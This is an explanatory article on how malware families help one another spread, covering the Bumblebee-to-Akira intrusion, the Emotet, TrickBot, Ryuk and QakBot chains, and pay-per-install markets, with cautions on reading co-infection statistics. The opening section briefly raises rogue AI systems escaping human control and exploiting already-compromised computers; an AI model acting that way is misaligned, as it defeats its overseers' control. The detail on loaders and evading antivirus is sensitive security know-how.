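# How malware families help one another spread, and whether rogue AI systems could do the same

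## Malware families, shared services and what it means for one to help another

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, such as by stealing passwords or locking files until the owner pays. Security researchers sort it into malware families, which are sets of malicious programs that share code and usually have one group behind them. Families often depend on one another. The operators of one may pay another gang to install it, rent servers from the same provider as their competitors, or get in through a security hole that an earlier intruder never closed. Defenders care about these connections because a minor infection can lead to a serious one. Rogue AI systems are AI systems that act outside the control and against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and they now raise the same question of whether one could benefit from a computer that another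 had already broken into.

### One infection from start to finish

In July 2025 someone searched Bing for OpManager, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks, and landed on an imitation of the real site. The installer there installed both OpManager and a piece of malware called Bumblebee. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* (2025), a reconstruction of the intrusion by security analysts, traces what happened over the next few days.

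Bumblebee is a loader, a program whose main job is to get onto a machine and install other malware there. Once running, it contacted two control servers, which send orders to infected machines. Criminals had been using Bumblebee in this way since late 2021, and the 2025 campaign affected more than one organization. A botnet is a large group of infected machines that one operator controls remotely. According to *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018), the owner of a botnet can use the machines himself or rent them out.

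About five hours after the first infection, Bumblebee installed a remote-control agent from a toolkit named AdaptixC2. This gave the intruders a backdoor (a hidden way into a machine, left by malware or an intruder) with its own control server. From then on, the intruders did most of the work themselves. They began with an administrator's powers because an IT administrator had run the fake installer. They created new accounts, copied the organization's stored passwords and installed RustDesk, an ordinary remote-access product, on several machines. They now had a foothold (working access that an attacker can return to), and would have kept it even if a defender had deleted Bumblebee. The later, fuller edition of The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* reports that they stole more than 75 gigabytes of data.

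Just under 44 hours after entry, the attackers ran their final payload, a family of ransomware called Akira. It encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money for restoring them. Two days later the intruders came back through RustDesk and encrypted another part of the network. Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, responded to a second intrusion in the same campaign, which began with a different fake IT tool and went from Bumblebee to Akira in nine hours.

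Break-ins now often end in ransomware. It was involved in 48 percent of the more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, up from 44 percent a year earlier.

Bumblebee clearly made it easier to deploy Akira, but the relationship between their operators is harder to determine. One group may have handled everything from the fake website to the ransom demand, or Bumblebee's operators may have sold their access to people who had Akira. Logs from a victim's machines show the order of events but not any business arrangement. Still, the same sequence occurred at two organizations in one month, so coincidence is unlikely.

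### Three forms of facilitation

Facilitation means that one program's presence, or what it leaves behind, makes it easier for another to spread or survive. The word comes from ecology. In 1999, Simberloff and Von Holle coined "invasional meltdown" for a process in which invading species "facilitate one another's invasion in various ways" and new invaders accumulate at an increasing rate. *Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) finds many pairs in which one invader helps another, but very few demonstrated cases of accelerating accumulation.

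Among malware families, facilitation takes three forms, which differ in how much the people involved have to do with each other:

- Partnership is an ongoing deal between groups. The operators of the loader Emotet, for example, installed the banking malware TrickBot on machines they already controlled.
- Market supply is a service on sale to any buyer, such as pay-per-install, in which a seller puts the customer's program on already infected machines for a price per machine.
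- Uncoordinated reuse is a stranger's use of what another left behind. Nimda, a self-spreading program of 2001, entered some web servers through backdoors that earlier worms had opened.

The market exists partly because writing malware and spreading it are different trades. Putman and colleagues point out that many developers lack the means to get their programs onto large numbers of computers, so they pay others a commission for each infected device. Other sellers offer bulletproof hosting, which means renting out servers and ignoring or obstructing complaints about abuse. Two gangs that rent from the same provider help each other less directly. The provider helps both, and the gangs may never attack the same victim, but each gang's rent helps keep the provider in business for the other.

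A customer who buys from the same seller every week begins to look like a partner, and an outsider who sees only the infected machines may be unable to tell a purchase from a standing agreement. Uncoordinated reuse is in principle easier to distinguish from either, because the first group gets nothing and may never learn that it helped. If a different gang had found and used the RustDesk access in the OpManager case, Bumblebee's operators would have facilitated that gang's attack too, without any message or payment between them.

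### Why two infections on one machine prove little

Suppose that a survey of computers turns up two families, A and B, on the same machines more often than chance seems to allow. It is tempting to conclude that A lets B in. The usual measure of such a pattern is lift:

lift = P(B given A) / P(B)

P(B) is the share of all machines with B, and P(B given A) is the share of machines with A that also have B. A lift of 1 means machines with A are as likely as the average machine to have B, and a lift of 2 means they are twice as likely.

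Lift can be well above 1 even when neither family helps the other. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 machines belong to careless owners who click on any link and never install updates. Families A and B each infect half of the careless owners' machines and 5 percent of the rest. Within each group the infections are independent, so having A doesn't change a machine's chance of catching B.

| Machines | Total | With A | With B | With both |
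|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owners | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 52 |

B infects 140 of the 1,000 machines, so P(B) is 0.14. Of the 140 machines with A, 52 also have B, so P(B given A) is about 0.37. The lift is therefore about 2.65. If the two infections were independent across the whole population, about 20 machines would be expected to have both, rather than the 52 that do.

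Carelessness is a shared cause of both infections, and it accounts for the entire excess. Inside either group the lift is exactly 1. For example, half of all careless machines have B, and so do half of the careless machines with A. A surveyor who knew which owners were careless could calculate lift separately for each group and would see no sign of help. In practice, surveyors don't have that information. Old software, weak passwords and a neglected network can also be shared causes, and correcting for one of them does not correct for the others. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the same lift, so even where one family did help the other, lift alone cannot show which one helped.

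Medicine has long had this problem. *A Probabilistic Model in Cross-Sectional Studies for Identifying Interactions* gives the example of malaria and worm infections, which may occur together in people because of shared social or environmental conditions, even if they don't interact biologically.

There is a subtler trap as well. Hamelin, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Coinfections by noninteracting pathogens are not independent and require new tests*, showed that lift can exceed 1 even if every host is equally easy to infect. In their model two diseases spread through a population, infection lasts for life, and neither disease affects the other. When a host with both diseases dies, one case of each disappears at the same moment, and an uninfected newcomer takes the host's place. Hosts that have lived longer have also had more time to catch both. Once the numbers settle down, the lift is

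1 + 1 / (R1 + R2 − 1)

where R1 and R2 are the numbers of new infections that a single case of each disease would cause over its lifetime in a wholly uninfected population, both greater than 1. With R1 at 5 and R2 at 2.5, lift comes to about 1.15. For computers, the counterpart of death is the day someone wipes or replaces the machine and every infection on it goes at once. The parallel is loose, since security software may also remove one family and miss another, but it gives a reason to expect some overlap even among identical machines.

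The correction can reverse a finding. Hamelin and colleagues re-examined survey data on strains of human papillomavirus. Their model, which assumes that strains do not interact, fitted the counts much better than the assumption that strains occur independently, and it left no clear discrepancy for interaction to explain. The same model did not fit data on strains of a plant fungus, a tick-borne bacterium and a malaria parasite, which suggests that the strains in each case interact or differ from one another in some other way.

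Cybercrime figures can be misread in the same way. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, 73 percent of ransomware victims had an earlier infostealer infection or a leak of credentials. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and similar secrets and sends them to its operator, so it is quite plausible that attackers used some of those passwords to get in and install the ransomware. The percentage doesn't show that they did. It would have to be compared with the rate among organizations that ransomware did not hit, and if most of those had suffered leaks too, the lift would be close to 1. Even a high lift would not show whether the attackers had used the leaked passwords or had found another way into a badly run network.

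A survey can also make the opposite error and find only the payload, because the loader was removed after delivering it. In the OpManager case, the intruders deleted files as they went, including the initial loaders. Anyone who searched those disks for malware without checking the logs could have found Akira and missed the loader that delivered it.

### Better evidence of help

The most direct evidence is a record of one program fetching or starting another. Analysts had such a record for Bumblebee and AdaptixC2. On a larger scale, researchers can watch a loader for months and collect what it installs. Most attention has gone to the final payload, according to *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders* (2022), but Rossow and colleagues followed 23 families of downloaders (another name for loaders) between February 2010 and February 2012.

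Such records can show that a delivery took place, but they are a poor source for a complete list of customers. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware operations that became targets for takedown, tracked the files that three families, Dridex, Upatre and Dorkbot, put on machines. Dridex delivered several known families, including backdoors and programs for financial fraud, but over eight weeks from the end of October, 95.8 percent of the files it dropped had no classification. Many of Upatre's deliveries were unwanted programs of the kind bundled with legitimate software, so an observed delivery does not necessarily connect two criminal gangs.

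A dependence written into the code is another strong sign. If B's code looks for a backdoor that only A creates, a common cause such as carelessness cannot explain it. B's author must have known of the backdoor and meant to use it. This evidence matters most for uncoordinated reuse, where there are no payments or messages for investigators to find. It does not show how many machines B entered that way, since B may try several routes and succeed mostly by the others.

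Facilitation is defined by how B would have fared without A, so the closest test is to see what happens to B when A is removed. If police seize A's control servers and new infections with B drop sharply soon afterwards, B probably relied on A. The inference is weaker if the police arrested some of B's operators in the same week, or if a security update closed B's other routes of infection.

A small drop is also ambiguous, because B's operators may have hired another loader. Ecologists distinguish between help that a species needs to establish itself and help that only improves its chances, and Ricciardi and Simberloff report that the second kind is more common in some ecosystems. They also warn against assuming that all help gives a species an advantage. An insect that pollinates an invading plant increases the plant's population only if a shortage of pollination was limiting it. Likewise,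 a loader that installs ransomware on machines the ransomware's operators could easily have reached themselves saves them some work but may add few victims. Estimating how many it adds requires a model of how each family spreads.

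## Emotet, TrickBot and the ransomware that followed them

Many of the Ryuk ransomware attacks of 2018 to 2020 began when Emotet infected an office computer, usually by email, and then installed TrickBot. TrickBot's operators stole passwords, explored the network and decided whether the victim was worth attacking further. If so, Ryuk encrypted the victim's files and the attackers demanded a ransom. This partnership is among the best documented between malware families, although the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

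### From banking trojans to loaders

Emotet appeared in June 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that poses as something harmless and steals from people who bank online. It copied the traffic between the victim's computer and the bank, according to *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023). Most banking trojans of the time instead inserted false content into a bank's web pages. Emotet's first victims were mainly customers of German banks, and customers of Austrian and Swiss banks followed within a year.

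In 2016 Emotet's developers gave it the ability to download other programs. By 2017 it was installing the banking trojans TrickBot and IcedID and the ransomware family UmbreCrypt. Emotet's developers now focused mainly on infecting more machines and sold access to them to other groups. Their own banking module eventually fell out of use. An infection could be expensive even without ransomware. Allentown, Pennsylvania, spent nearly $1 million cleaning up after one in February 2018.

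TrickBot, first seen in 2016, also began as a tool for stealing from bank accounts. Intel 471's *Understanding the relationship between Emotet, Ryuk and TrickBot* (2020), written by analysts who monitored the control servers of both botnets, explains why bank theft became less attractive. The thieves needed money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their own accounts and pass them on. They also had to keep their fake bank pages up to date and replace infected machines they lost. Meanwhile, banks were getting better at spotting fraudulent transfers. A ransomware victim pays the attackers directly in bitcoin, and much the same method works on most company networks.

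Ransomware made access to office computers more valuable to criminals. A bank thief could gain little from a computer that nobody used for banking, but a ransomware gang could use it to reach the rest of the company.

### From an email to an encrypted network

The email usually carried a Word or Excel document, and some messages looked like replies to mail the recipient had sent. If the recipient allowed the document to run its macros (small programs stored inside it), a macro started the download of Emotet. The macro could try several web addresses, so the attack still worked if one was offline.

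Emotet then contacted its control servers at intervals and downloaded whatever they sent. Some of the downloads were Emotet's own modules, such as one that sent more malicious email from the victim's machine. The servers also regularly sent TrickBot.

TrickBot was a collection of modules. Cybereason's *A One-two Punch of Emotet, TrickBot, & Ryuk Stealing & Ransoming Data* describes how they worked in attacks on companies in Europe and the United States from January 2019. The modules collected passwords from browsers and Outlook, copied mail files, let an attacker watch and control the screen, and spread TrickBot to other machines on the network. One module searched for the computers most useful to the attackers, chiefly the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a Windows network.

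People then took over the attack from the automated malware. Intel 471 found that TrickBot's operators loaded Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing toolkit that criminals also use, only onto machines that matched a certain profile. According to Cybereason, the operators checked whether the victim belonged to an industry that interested them. Most TrickBot infections never led to a Ryuk ransomware attack.

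Security companies called this "targeted" ransomware. Grooten (2019), in *VB2019 papers*, thought the word misleading, because the gangs rarely picked an organization in advance and instead attacked ones that were already infected, often with Emotet. The two accounts could both be right if Emotet's spam determined which organizations were available and the operators then selected the ones most likely to pay.

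Once the attackers controlled the domain controller, they could install Ryuk across the whole network whenever they liked. Ryuk also deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps on each machine. Cybereason describes TrickBot as downloading Ryuk, but Intel 471 and another security company, Kryptos Logic, found that people usually installed it by hand with other tools. If they are right, someone usually had to decide to install Ryuk after the infection, which gave defenders some time to act. Defenders had to remove Emotet as well as TrickBot, because Emotet was often still on the network and could reinstall TrickBot.

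From 2020 a newer ransomware family, Conti, played the same role in the chain. By January 2022 its victims had paid more than $150 million, according to an FBI estimate in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026). Conti had more than 1,000 victims, in 47 American states and 31 other countries.

### How investigators established the links

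The best evidence for the link between Emotet and TrickBot comes from TrickBot's code. Each copy carried a tag of letters and a number, such as "fred372". The letters seem to identify a customer and the number a campaign. Over about 18 months, Intel 471 collected 37,000 different copies, which had about 1,000 tags but only 59 sets of letters.

The company then compared the tags with how each copy had reached its victim. Every copy with a "mor" tag had come through Emotet. All those with "sin", "tin" or "win" had come through IcedID, while those with "jim", "lib" and "tot" probably spread mainly by spam. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a link between Emotet and TrickBot than finding both on the same machine. A careless owner might catch both separately, but that would not explain why TrickBot's tags matched the way it was delivered.

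Ryuk is harder to link to particular tags. Because people chose the victims and installed it by hand, Intel 471 could trace few Ryuk samples back to a tag and relied partly on what others had told it privately. Those sources mentioned "mor" most often. But "mor" did not appear until September 2019, and the connection between TrickBot and Ryuk goes back to at least January of that year, so other TrickBot customers must have been involved. Several organizations had publicly linked Ryuk attacks to another tag, "ono". Emotet also resumed activity in September 2019 after a summer break. A new arrangement between Emotet's operators and the "mor" customer would explain the timing, but there is no direct evidence of one.

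The early evidence for the whole sequence came from Kryptos Logic. In January 2019 it searched its records of botnet traffic for organizations that had reportedly suffered Ryuk attacks over the holidays. More than one of them had been infected with Emotet during 2018, for weeks before Ryuk appeared. Its timeline also included an October 2018 attack on the Onslow Water Authority, an American utility.

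The overlap alone would not prove much, because there was no comparison with organizations that Ryuk had not attacked. But Kryptos Logic had also seen Emotet's servers send out TrickBot, and had rarely, if ever, seen them send Ryuk directly. The order of infection was consistent with those deliveries.

Boyarchuk and colleagues later recorded nine waves of Emotet attacks on customers of the software company VMware between January and June 2022. They also built a modified copy of Emotet that connected to the control servers and collected what the servers sent. This gave them a direct view of a loader at work, but little information about the loader's customers. The eight modules they describe were all for Emotet's own use, and included tools for sending spam and for stealing passwords and credit card numbers.

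### Why suspicion fell on North Korea

When Ryuk first attracted attention, some reports blamed North Korea. Check Point, a security company, had linked Ryuk's code to an older ransomware family called Hermes, which the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had used when it broke into the Far Eastern International Bank. If both programs had the same author, Ryuk might be Lazarus's work too.

That inference fails because other people could get the code. The security company McAfee reported that the source code had been on offer in underground forums for some time. Investigators of the bank theft also suspected that Lazarus had used Hermes there only as a distraction.

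The infection chain then showed that the attacks could be explained without a state's involvement. Organizations that Ryuk attacked had first been infected with Emotet, which spread through mass spam, and then with TrickBot, which thieves used to steal from bank accounts. Kryptos Logic did not claim that this ruled out North Korea, since criminals will sell access to anyone who pays, and a government could be among the buyers.

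Later arrests support the same conclusion. *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million* (Greig, 2026) names Ryuk suspects who include two Armenians and two Ukrainians. Experts have connected the gang with the Russian group behind TrickBot. The mistake is easy to repeat wherever criminals trade access, because the last program to run on a machine may have come from different people than the first.

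### QakBot and its ransomware partners

Emotet also delivered QakBot, which dates from 2008. QakBot's operators ran their own large botnet and supplied access to several ransomware gangs, so QakBot was both a payload and a loader.

Much more is known about QakBot's business terms than about Emotet's because of the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), which indicts the Moscow resident whom prosecutors call QakBot's leader. They allege that he and his associates gave or sold access to infected computers to eight ransomware groups, including Conti, REvil, Egregor and Black Basta, and that when a victim paid, he received a percentage of the ransom that varied by group. For six attacks, prosecutors give the date of the QakBot infection and the date and amount of his payment.

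| Victim | QakBot infection | Ransomware | Share received | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company, Nebraska | October 1, 2021 | Conti | October 4, 2021 | 15.25 |
| Manufacturer, Wisconsin | December 7, 2021 | Conti | December 16, 2021 | 5.07 |
| Real estate company, Canada | December 22, 2021 | Conti | January 25, 2022 | 2.28 |
| Marketing company, Wisconsin | April 27, 2022 | Black Basta | May 12, 2022 | 4.00 |
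| Music company, Tennessee | November 14, 2022 | Black Basta | December 20, 2022 | 19.15 |
| Communications company, Colorado | February 22, 2023 | Black Basta | March 20, 2023 | 17.98 |

The money arrived between 3 and 36 days after the infection. If the allegations are true, these payments show that the people behind the loader had a deal with the people behind the ransomware. In the Bumblebee case, logs from a victim's machines were not enough to tell whether such a deal existed. This kind of deal can last because a seller who takes a percentage of the ransom earns more when the buyer finds a victim that can afford a large one, whereas a seller who charges a fixed price per machine earns the same amount whatever the victim pays.

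In August 2023 the United States and six European countries took down QakBot's network. The FBI got into its servers and found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI then redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers. According to Courthouse News, those servers sent the infected computers a command to download a file that uninstalled QakBot. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

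Investigators found that QakBot's administrators collected fees on about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. FBI officials told The Record and other news outlets that QakBot had infected millions of computers over its lifetime and cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few of those infections ended in ransomware. According to the indictment, ransomware hit hundreds of victims, while the FBI identified 700,000 infected computers. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one victim may own thousands of computers, but the gap suggests that ransomware gangs used only a small part of the access QakBot could offer them.

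The partnerships continued after the group lost its botnet. Prosecutors allege, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, that Gallyamov's group tricked employees into granting access by flooding their inboxes with unwanted subscriptions and then posing as IT staff offering to help. These attacks continued until at least January 2025, and the group kept working with Black Basta and another ransomware gang, Cactus. Black Basta had therefore depended more on QakBot's operators than on QakBot itself.

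### Emotet's takedown and its return through TrickBot

Police moved against Emotet in January 2021, two and a half years before they moved against QakBot. Authorities from eight countries, with Europol coordinating, seized control of Emotet's servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people who had helped run them. The investigators then used Emotet's update system to send infected machines a version that would uninstall itself on a set date in April.

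Boyarchuk and colleagues report that other loaders, including BazarLoader and IcedID, soon took Emotet's place. The TrickBot group was well placed to manage without Emotet because, according to German police, it spread BazarLoader itself. Conti remained active until 2022. Emotet had been useful to the ransomware gangs, but they could keep operating without it. We cannot work out from this history how many victims Emotet's absence spared, because the gangs were changing their methods and their ransomware at the same time.

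TrickBot had also survived a takedown attempt. In October 2020, Microsoft and several partners tried to cut the botnet off from its control servers, and they soon reported disabling 120 of the 128 they had identified. The group behind TrickBot rebuilt enough of the network to keep infecting machines, and a year later TrickBot helped Emotet return.

On November 14, 2021, researchers noticed that machines infected with TrickBot were downloading a program that turned out to be a new version of Emotet. Its operators had changed the encryption but kept much of the old code. They could use computers that TrickBot already controlled, so they didn't have to restart with a spam campaign and no machines to send it from. The new Emotet was soon sending malicious email. Many researchers believe that members of the Conti gang pushed for its return, which is plausible because Emotet would give them new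 victims.

TrickBot had occasionally helped Emotet before. On three days in early 2020, Intel 471 saw TrickBot copies with the "mor" tag download Emotet. The company had recorded millions of events on the botnets' control servers since August 2018 and had seen nothing else like it. Its analysts concluded that the people behind "mor" might have direct access to Emotet or some relationship with its operators, but could not tell how close that relationship was. Emotet's rebuilding in 2021 strengthens the case that it was close. Someone with control over TrickBot was willing to use its infected machines to bring back another botnet, which is hard to explain as an ordinary sale to a customer.

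Within a month Emotet was delivering Cobalt Strike directly, so ransomware operators could reach a promising network without waiting for TrickBot. Emotet's operators also ran two separate botnets instead of the three they had before the takedown. Boyarchuk and colleagues extracted the lists of control servers from almost 24,000 copies of Emotet and found 328 internet addresses. Only one address served both botnets, so if police seized one botnet, the operators could continue with the other. Most of the addresses probably belonged to hacked legitimate servers relaying traffic, which made the real control servers harder to find.

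### Who earned what

Emotet's operators made money by selling access. It is not publicly known what TrickBot's group paid them, or whether it paid a fixed price or a share of later profits. QakBot's percentage deals show that a loader's operators and a ransomware gang could share profits at the time, but they are not evidence that Emotet's operators did so.

Accounts differ on how the TrickBot business was organized. In 2020 Intel 471 thought a single group ran it as malware-as-a-service, renting the malware, with updates and support, to a small number of experienced criminals. German police describe something closer to a single large organization. They say the group had more than 100 members at times, spread Ryuk and Conti as well as TrickBot, and made hundreds of millions of euros, according to The Insider's *Alleged Trickbot hacker wanted by Germany served as adviser to deputy chair* (2026).

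Both accounts could be accurate if the group carried out its own ransomware attacks and also rented TrickBot to outsiders. The step from TrickBot to Ryuk or Conti would then sometimes have been a handover between colleagues. The clearest deals between separate groups would have been those in which Emotet provided access for TrickBot and QakBot provided it for Conti.

Ransomware brought in most of the visible money. The FBI counted more than $61 million in Ryuk payments in 2018 and 2019. Greig reports that prosecutors held one Ryuk member and his associates responsible for more than 2,400 attacks and said that they had received at least $15 million. Victims lost far more than the gangs gained. Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, put the cost of a single Ryuk attack at $67 million. According to evidence given to a U.S. Senate hearing and cited by The Insider, more than 200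 Ryuk attacks led to nearly $100 million in lost revenue for medical organizations and roughly $500 million in recovery costs.

### Where the groups stand in 2026

Emotet's last well-documented campaign was in March 2023, when it returned from a four-month break with emails that imitated existing conversations. QakBot's old botnet has been gone since August 2023. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against its alleged leader, Gallyamov, in May 2025, he was believed to be in Russia and out of reach of American police. The department was also trying to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency it had seized from him.

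The most prominent TrickBot suspect is Vitaly Kovalev, who German police believe founded and led the group under the names Stern and Ben. Interpol issued a notice for him as a result of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against loaders and the people behind them. In July 2026 the European Union added him to its sanctions list.

None of this has forced Kovalev into hiding. In August 2025 Vladislav Davankov, a deputy speaker of Russia's parliament, publicly introduced him as an entrepreneur who had invested in medical technology and had been advising Davankov for over a year. Davankov's party, New People, later nominated Kovalev for parliament, but his name was no longer on the party's candidate list when election officials certified it in July 2026, as Meduza's *German police call Vitaly Kovalev a founder of Trickbot* (2026) reports.

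Courts have had more success with people who worked outside Russia. Two received American prison sentences in September 2026. Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian extradited from Ukraine, got two years for his part in Ryuk attacks and must repay victims about $1.2 million. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian living in Ireland, got four years over Conti. He broke into networks for the gang and helped develop its tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he worked for other ransomware operations after Conti ended, until his arrest.

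## Pay-per-install services and rented botnets

Emotet's operators worked with a small number of groups. Criminals without such connections can buy infections from a pay-per-install service, which accepts almost anyone who pays. Customers supply a program and choose how many computers it should run on and in which countries. They don't need to know who infected those computers or how.

### How the market works

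Many pay-per-install services buy their infections from affiliates, people who specialize in getting malware onto machines. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) describes affiliates who tricked people into installing malware, hid it in free programs on file-sharing networks, or used websites that exploited security flaws. Botnet owners could also become affiliates to earn extra income from machines they already controlled.

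The service gives each affiliate a copy of its downloader that contains the affiliate's identifier. Once the downloader is running on a victim's machine, it fetches and starts the customers' programs, then sends the identifier back to the service, which credits the affiliate. Affiliates therefore earn nothing until the programs have been started, and a customer pays only once for each machine.

Prices depend on the country. Around 2010, a thousand installs cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in other European countries and less than $10 in most of the rest of the world. In the cheapest countries, mostly in Asia, they cost about $7.50. Which machines a customer needs depends on the program he wants to install. Fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying for a useless product, only works on victims who can read the warnings and have a way to pay.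 A program that sends spam can use almost any machine with an internet connection.

The services often sold the same machine to several customers at once, and customers had no good way to check whether they were sharing. They helped one another by keeping the affiliates in business, but each extra program also made the computer's owner more likely to notice something wrong and remove all the programs.

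### Four things a criminal can buy

Pay-per-install is easy to confuse with three other trades.

| Trade | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-install | His own program running on an agreed number of machines | Supply the program and make money from it |
| Botnet rental | Temporary use of machines that remain under the owner's control | Decide what the machines should do, such as send spam |
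| Malware-as-a-service | A program, with updates and support | Infect victims, or pay someone else to |
| Initial access brokerage | A way into one organization's network | Carry out the rest of the attack |

Initial access brokers differ most from the other sellers because they sell access to particular victims. A broker might offer a stolen remote login for a manufacturer's network and advertise the company's country and annual revenue, which help a ransomware gang estimate how much it could demand. A pay-per-install service sets its prices by country, and its operators usually don't know or care who owns the machines.

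One criminal can take part in several of these trades. He might rent a loader as malware-as-a-service, infect thousands of machines with it and then sell installs on them. If one of those machines belongs to a large company, he can sell access to it separately for much more.

### Inside four services

Caballero and colleagues studied the market by posing as infected machines. They chose four services, which they call LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob, and worked out how each one's downloader requested programs. They wrote software to send the same requests. It collected the programs without running them and did not report any installs, so that no affiliate would be paid.

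The requests came from 15 countries, through the anonymity network Tor. Zlob seemed to block Tor, so the researchers reached it from rented cloud computers in two countries. Zlob's operators banned one of the researchers' machines during testing. Between August 2010 and February 2011, the team made 1,060,895 downloads, which contained 9,153 different files.

Caballero and colleagues identified the files by running them on isolated machines and grouping them by the network traffic they produced. The downloads from August fell into 57 families, including 12 of the 20 that the security company FireEye listed as the most common. Five others on the list were missing, and the remaining three names were probably generic labels rather than real families.

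This shows that many leading families used pay-per-install services, but not how much they depended on them, because the researchers did not measure what share of a family's infections came through the services. Five of the 12 families were themselves downloaders, so some of what the researchers saw was malware distributors buying from other distributors.

Customers seem to have been free to change supplier. Of the 20 families the researchers collected most often in August, seven came from more than one service. Three of the seven were kits that anyone could buy, so different criminals may have been using different services to spread them. The other four, including the spam program Grum, more likely each had a single owner who was buying from two or three services at once.

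Customers also repacked their programs to avoid detection. Repacking changes a file's contents without changing what the program does, so antivirus software looking for the old file misses the new one. Customers did this every 11 days on average across all families and every 6.5 days for the ten most-collected ones, though two slow families raise the second average. Half of the ten changed their files at least every two and a half days, and a fake antivirus program called Securitysuite did so more than twice a day. Zlob's service changed the downloader it gave to affiliates even more often. When the researchers requested it 27 times in a row, they got 27 different files.

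### Services that resold one another's installs

Some of the programs the services delivered were downloaders for other services. LoaderAdv affiliate 701 paid GoldInstall to spread his LoaderAdv downloader in the United States, Canada and Europe for four days. Affiliate 515 spread his LoaderAdv downloader through LoaderAdv itself for 20 hours.

The researchers guess that these affiliates were exploiting price differences. To use invented numbers, suppose a service pays affiliates $100 per thousand installs and sells the same machines to five customers at $60 per thousand each. The service takes in $300 and keeps $200. An affiliate who buys a thousand installs from the service at $60 and sells them back at $100 makes $40, if the service doesn't notice. Caballero and colleagues suspect that a service could detect this within its own network and refuse to pay twice for one machine. It would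 be harder to detect if the affiliate bought from a competitor.

Reselling can quickly fill a machine with malware. When the researchers let a single LoaderAdv downloader run under supervision, it led to at least ten other programs being installed in less than ten minutes. These included GoldInstall's downloader, the spam program Rustock and the information stealer Zbot. Rustock and Zbot could therefore often appear on the same machines just because they shared a supplier.

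### Do adware companies also spread malware?

A second pay-per-install industry operates more openly. It distributes potentially unwanted programs, such as adware and dubious "cleanup" tools, usually by adding them to the installers of free programs. The user agrees to the installation, often without realizing it. According to *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016), developers of such programs paid between $0.10 and $1.50 per install, and the industry caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did.

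Researchers have disagreed about whether this industry also distributes malware. If it does, computers with adware may be more likely to get malware, and action against an adware distributor could also stop some malware from spreading.

Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero found little connection between unwanted programs and malware in *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (2016). They used antivirus records from 3.9 million computers, covering January 2013 to July 2014, to trace which programs had installed others. Unwanted programs had downloaded malware only 5,586 times. Malware had downloaded unwanted programs about 11,000 times, or 0.03 percent of all downloads of unwanted programs. Price may be one reason. Affiliates in the commercial market earned an average of $1.30 per American install in 2016, whereas the services that secretly installed malware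 had paid at most $0.18. The commercial companies also had a reputation with antivirus vendors to protect.

The 2016 study of the commercial industry did not find much overlap either. But *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (Kwon, Srinivas and colleagues, 2016) found that 3,345 of 9,103 downloaders (36.7 percent) took part in both malware and unwanted-software campaigns.

Kwon's team instead counted groups of downloaders that repeatedly fetched files from the same websites within three days of one another, which suggested that someone was controlling them remotely. It called each group a lockstep. If any downloader in a lockstep had fetched malware, the team counted the whole lockstep as a malware operation. If none had, but at least one had fetched an unwanted program, the team counted it as an unwanted-software operation.

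If downloaders A, B and C all used the same three websites and only A fetched malware, the team would count all three as part of a malware operation. If B and C later joined D in another lockstep that delivered only adware, the team would count B and C as part of both kinds of operation, although neither had ever downloaded malware.

This was common in the real data. Only 100 of the 3,345 overlapping downloaders had themselves delivered files known to be malicious. Those 100 were about 1 percent of all downloaders in the study, much closer to the share Kotzias and colleagues found, although they counted downloads rather than downloaders.

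The indirect links still matter. Sets of downloaders that keep using the same websites at the same times, called locksteps, may belong to one company operating under several names, or to separate groups that rent from the same supplier. Kotzias and colleagues could easily miss such links because they identified the makers of unwanted programs by their digital signatures, and in the locksteps of one commercial service, Somoto, an average of 90.6 percent of downloaders had no valid signature.

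Other differences widened the gap. Kotzias and colleagues counted only 70 malware families and left out malware with generic labels. The study of the commercial industry used American machines and a later period, while Kwon and colleagues had data from 72 countries. But 83 percent of the files in Kwon's data had never been submitted to VirusTotal, the scanning service the team used to recognize malware. The team therefore probably undercounted direct malware deliveries.

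Taken together, the studies suggest that adware rarely installed malware directly, but that the two businesses often used the same distribution networks.

### SmokeLoader, PrivateLoader and Amadey

This market has continued with more recent loaders, and as in 2010, some distributors have been customers of other distributors. PrivateLoader, which appeared in 2021, reached victims through websites that claimed to offer pirated software. Intel 471 reported in 2022 that PrivateLoader often installed the infostealers RedLine and Vidar, as well as SmokeLoader, a loader active since 2011. SmokeLoader in turn installed Amadey, a loader that criminals sell to other criminals.

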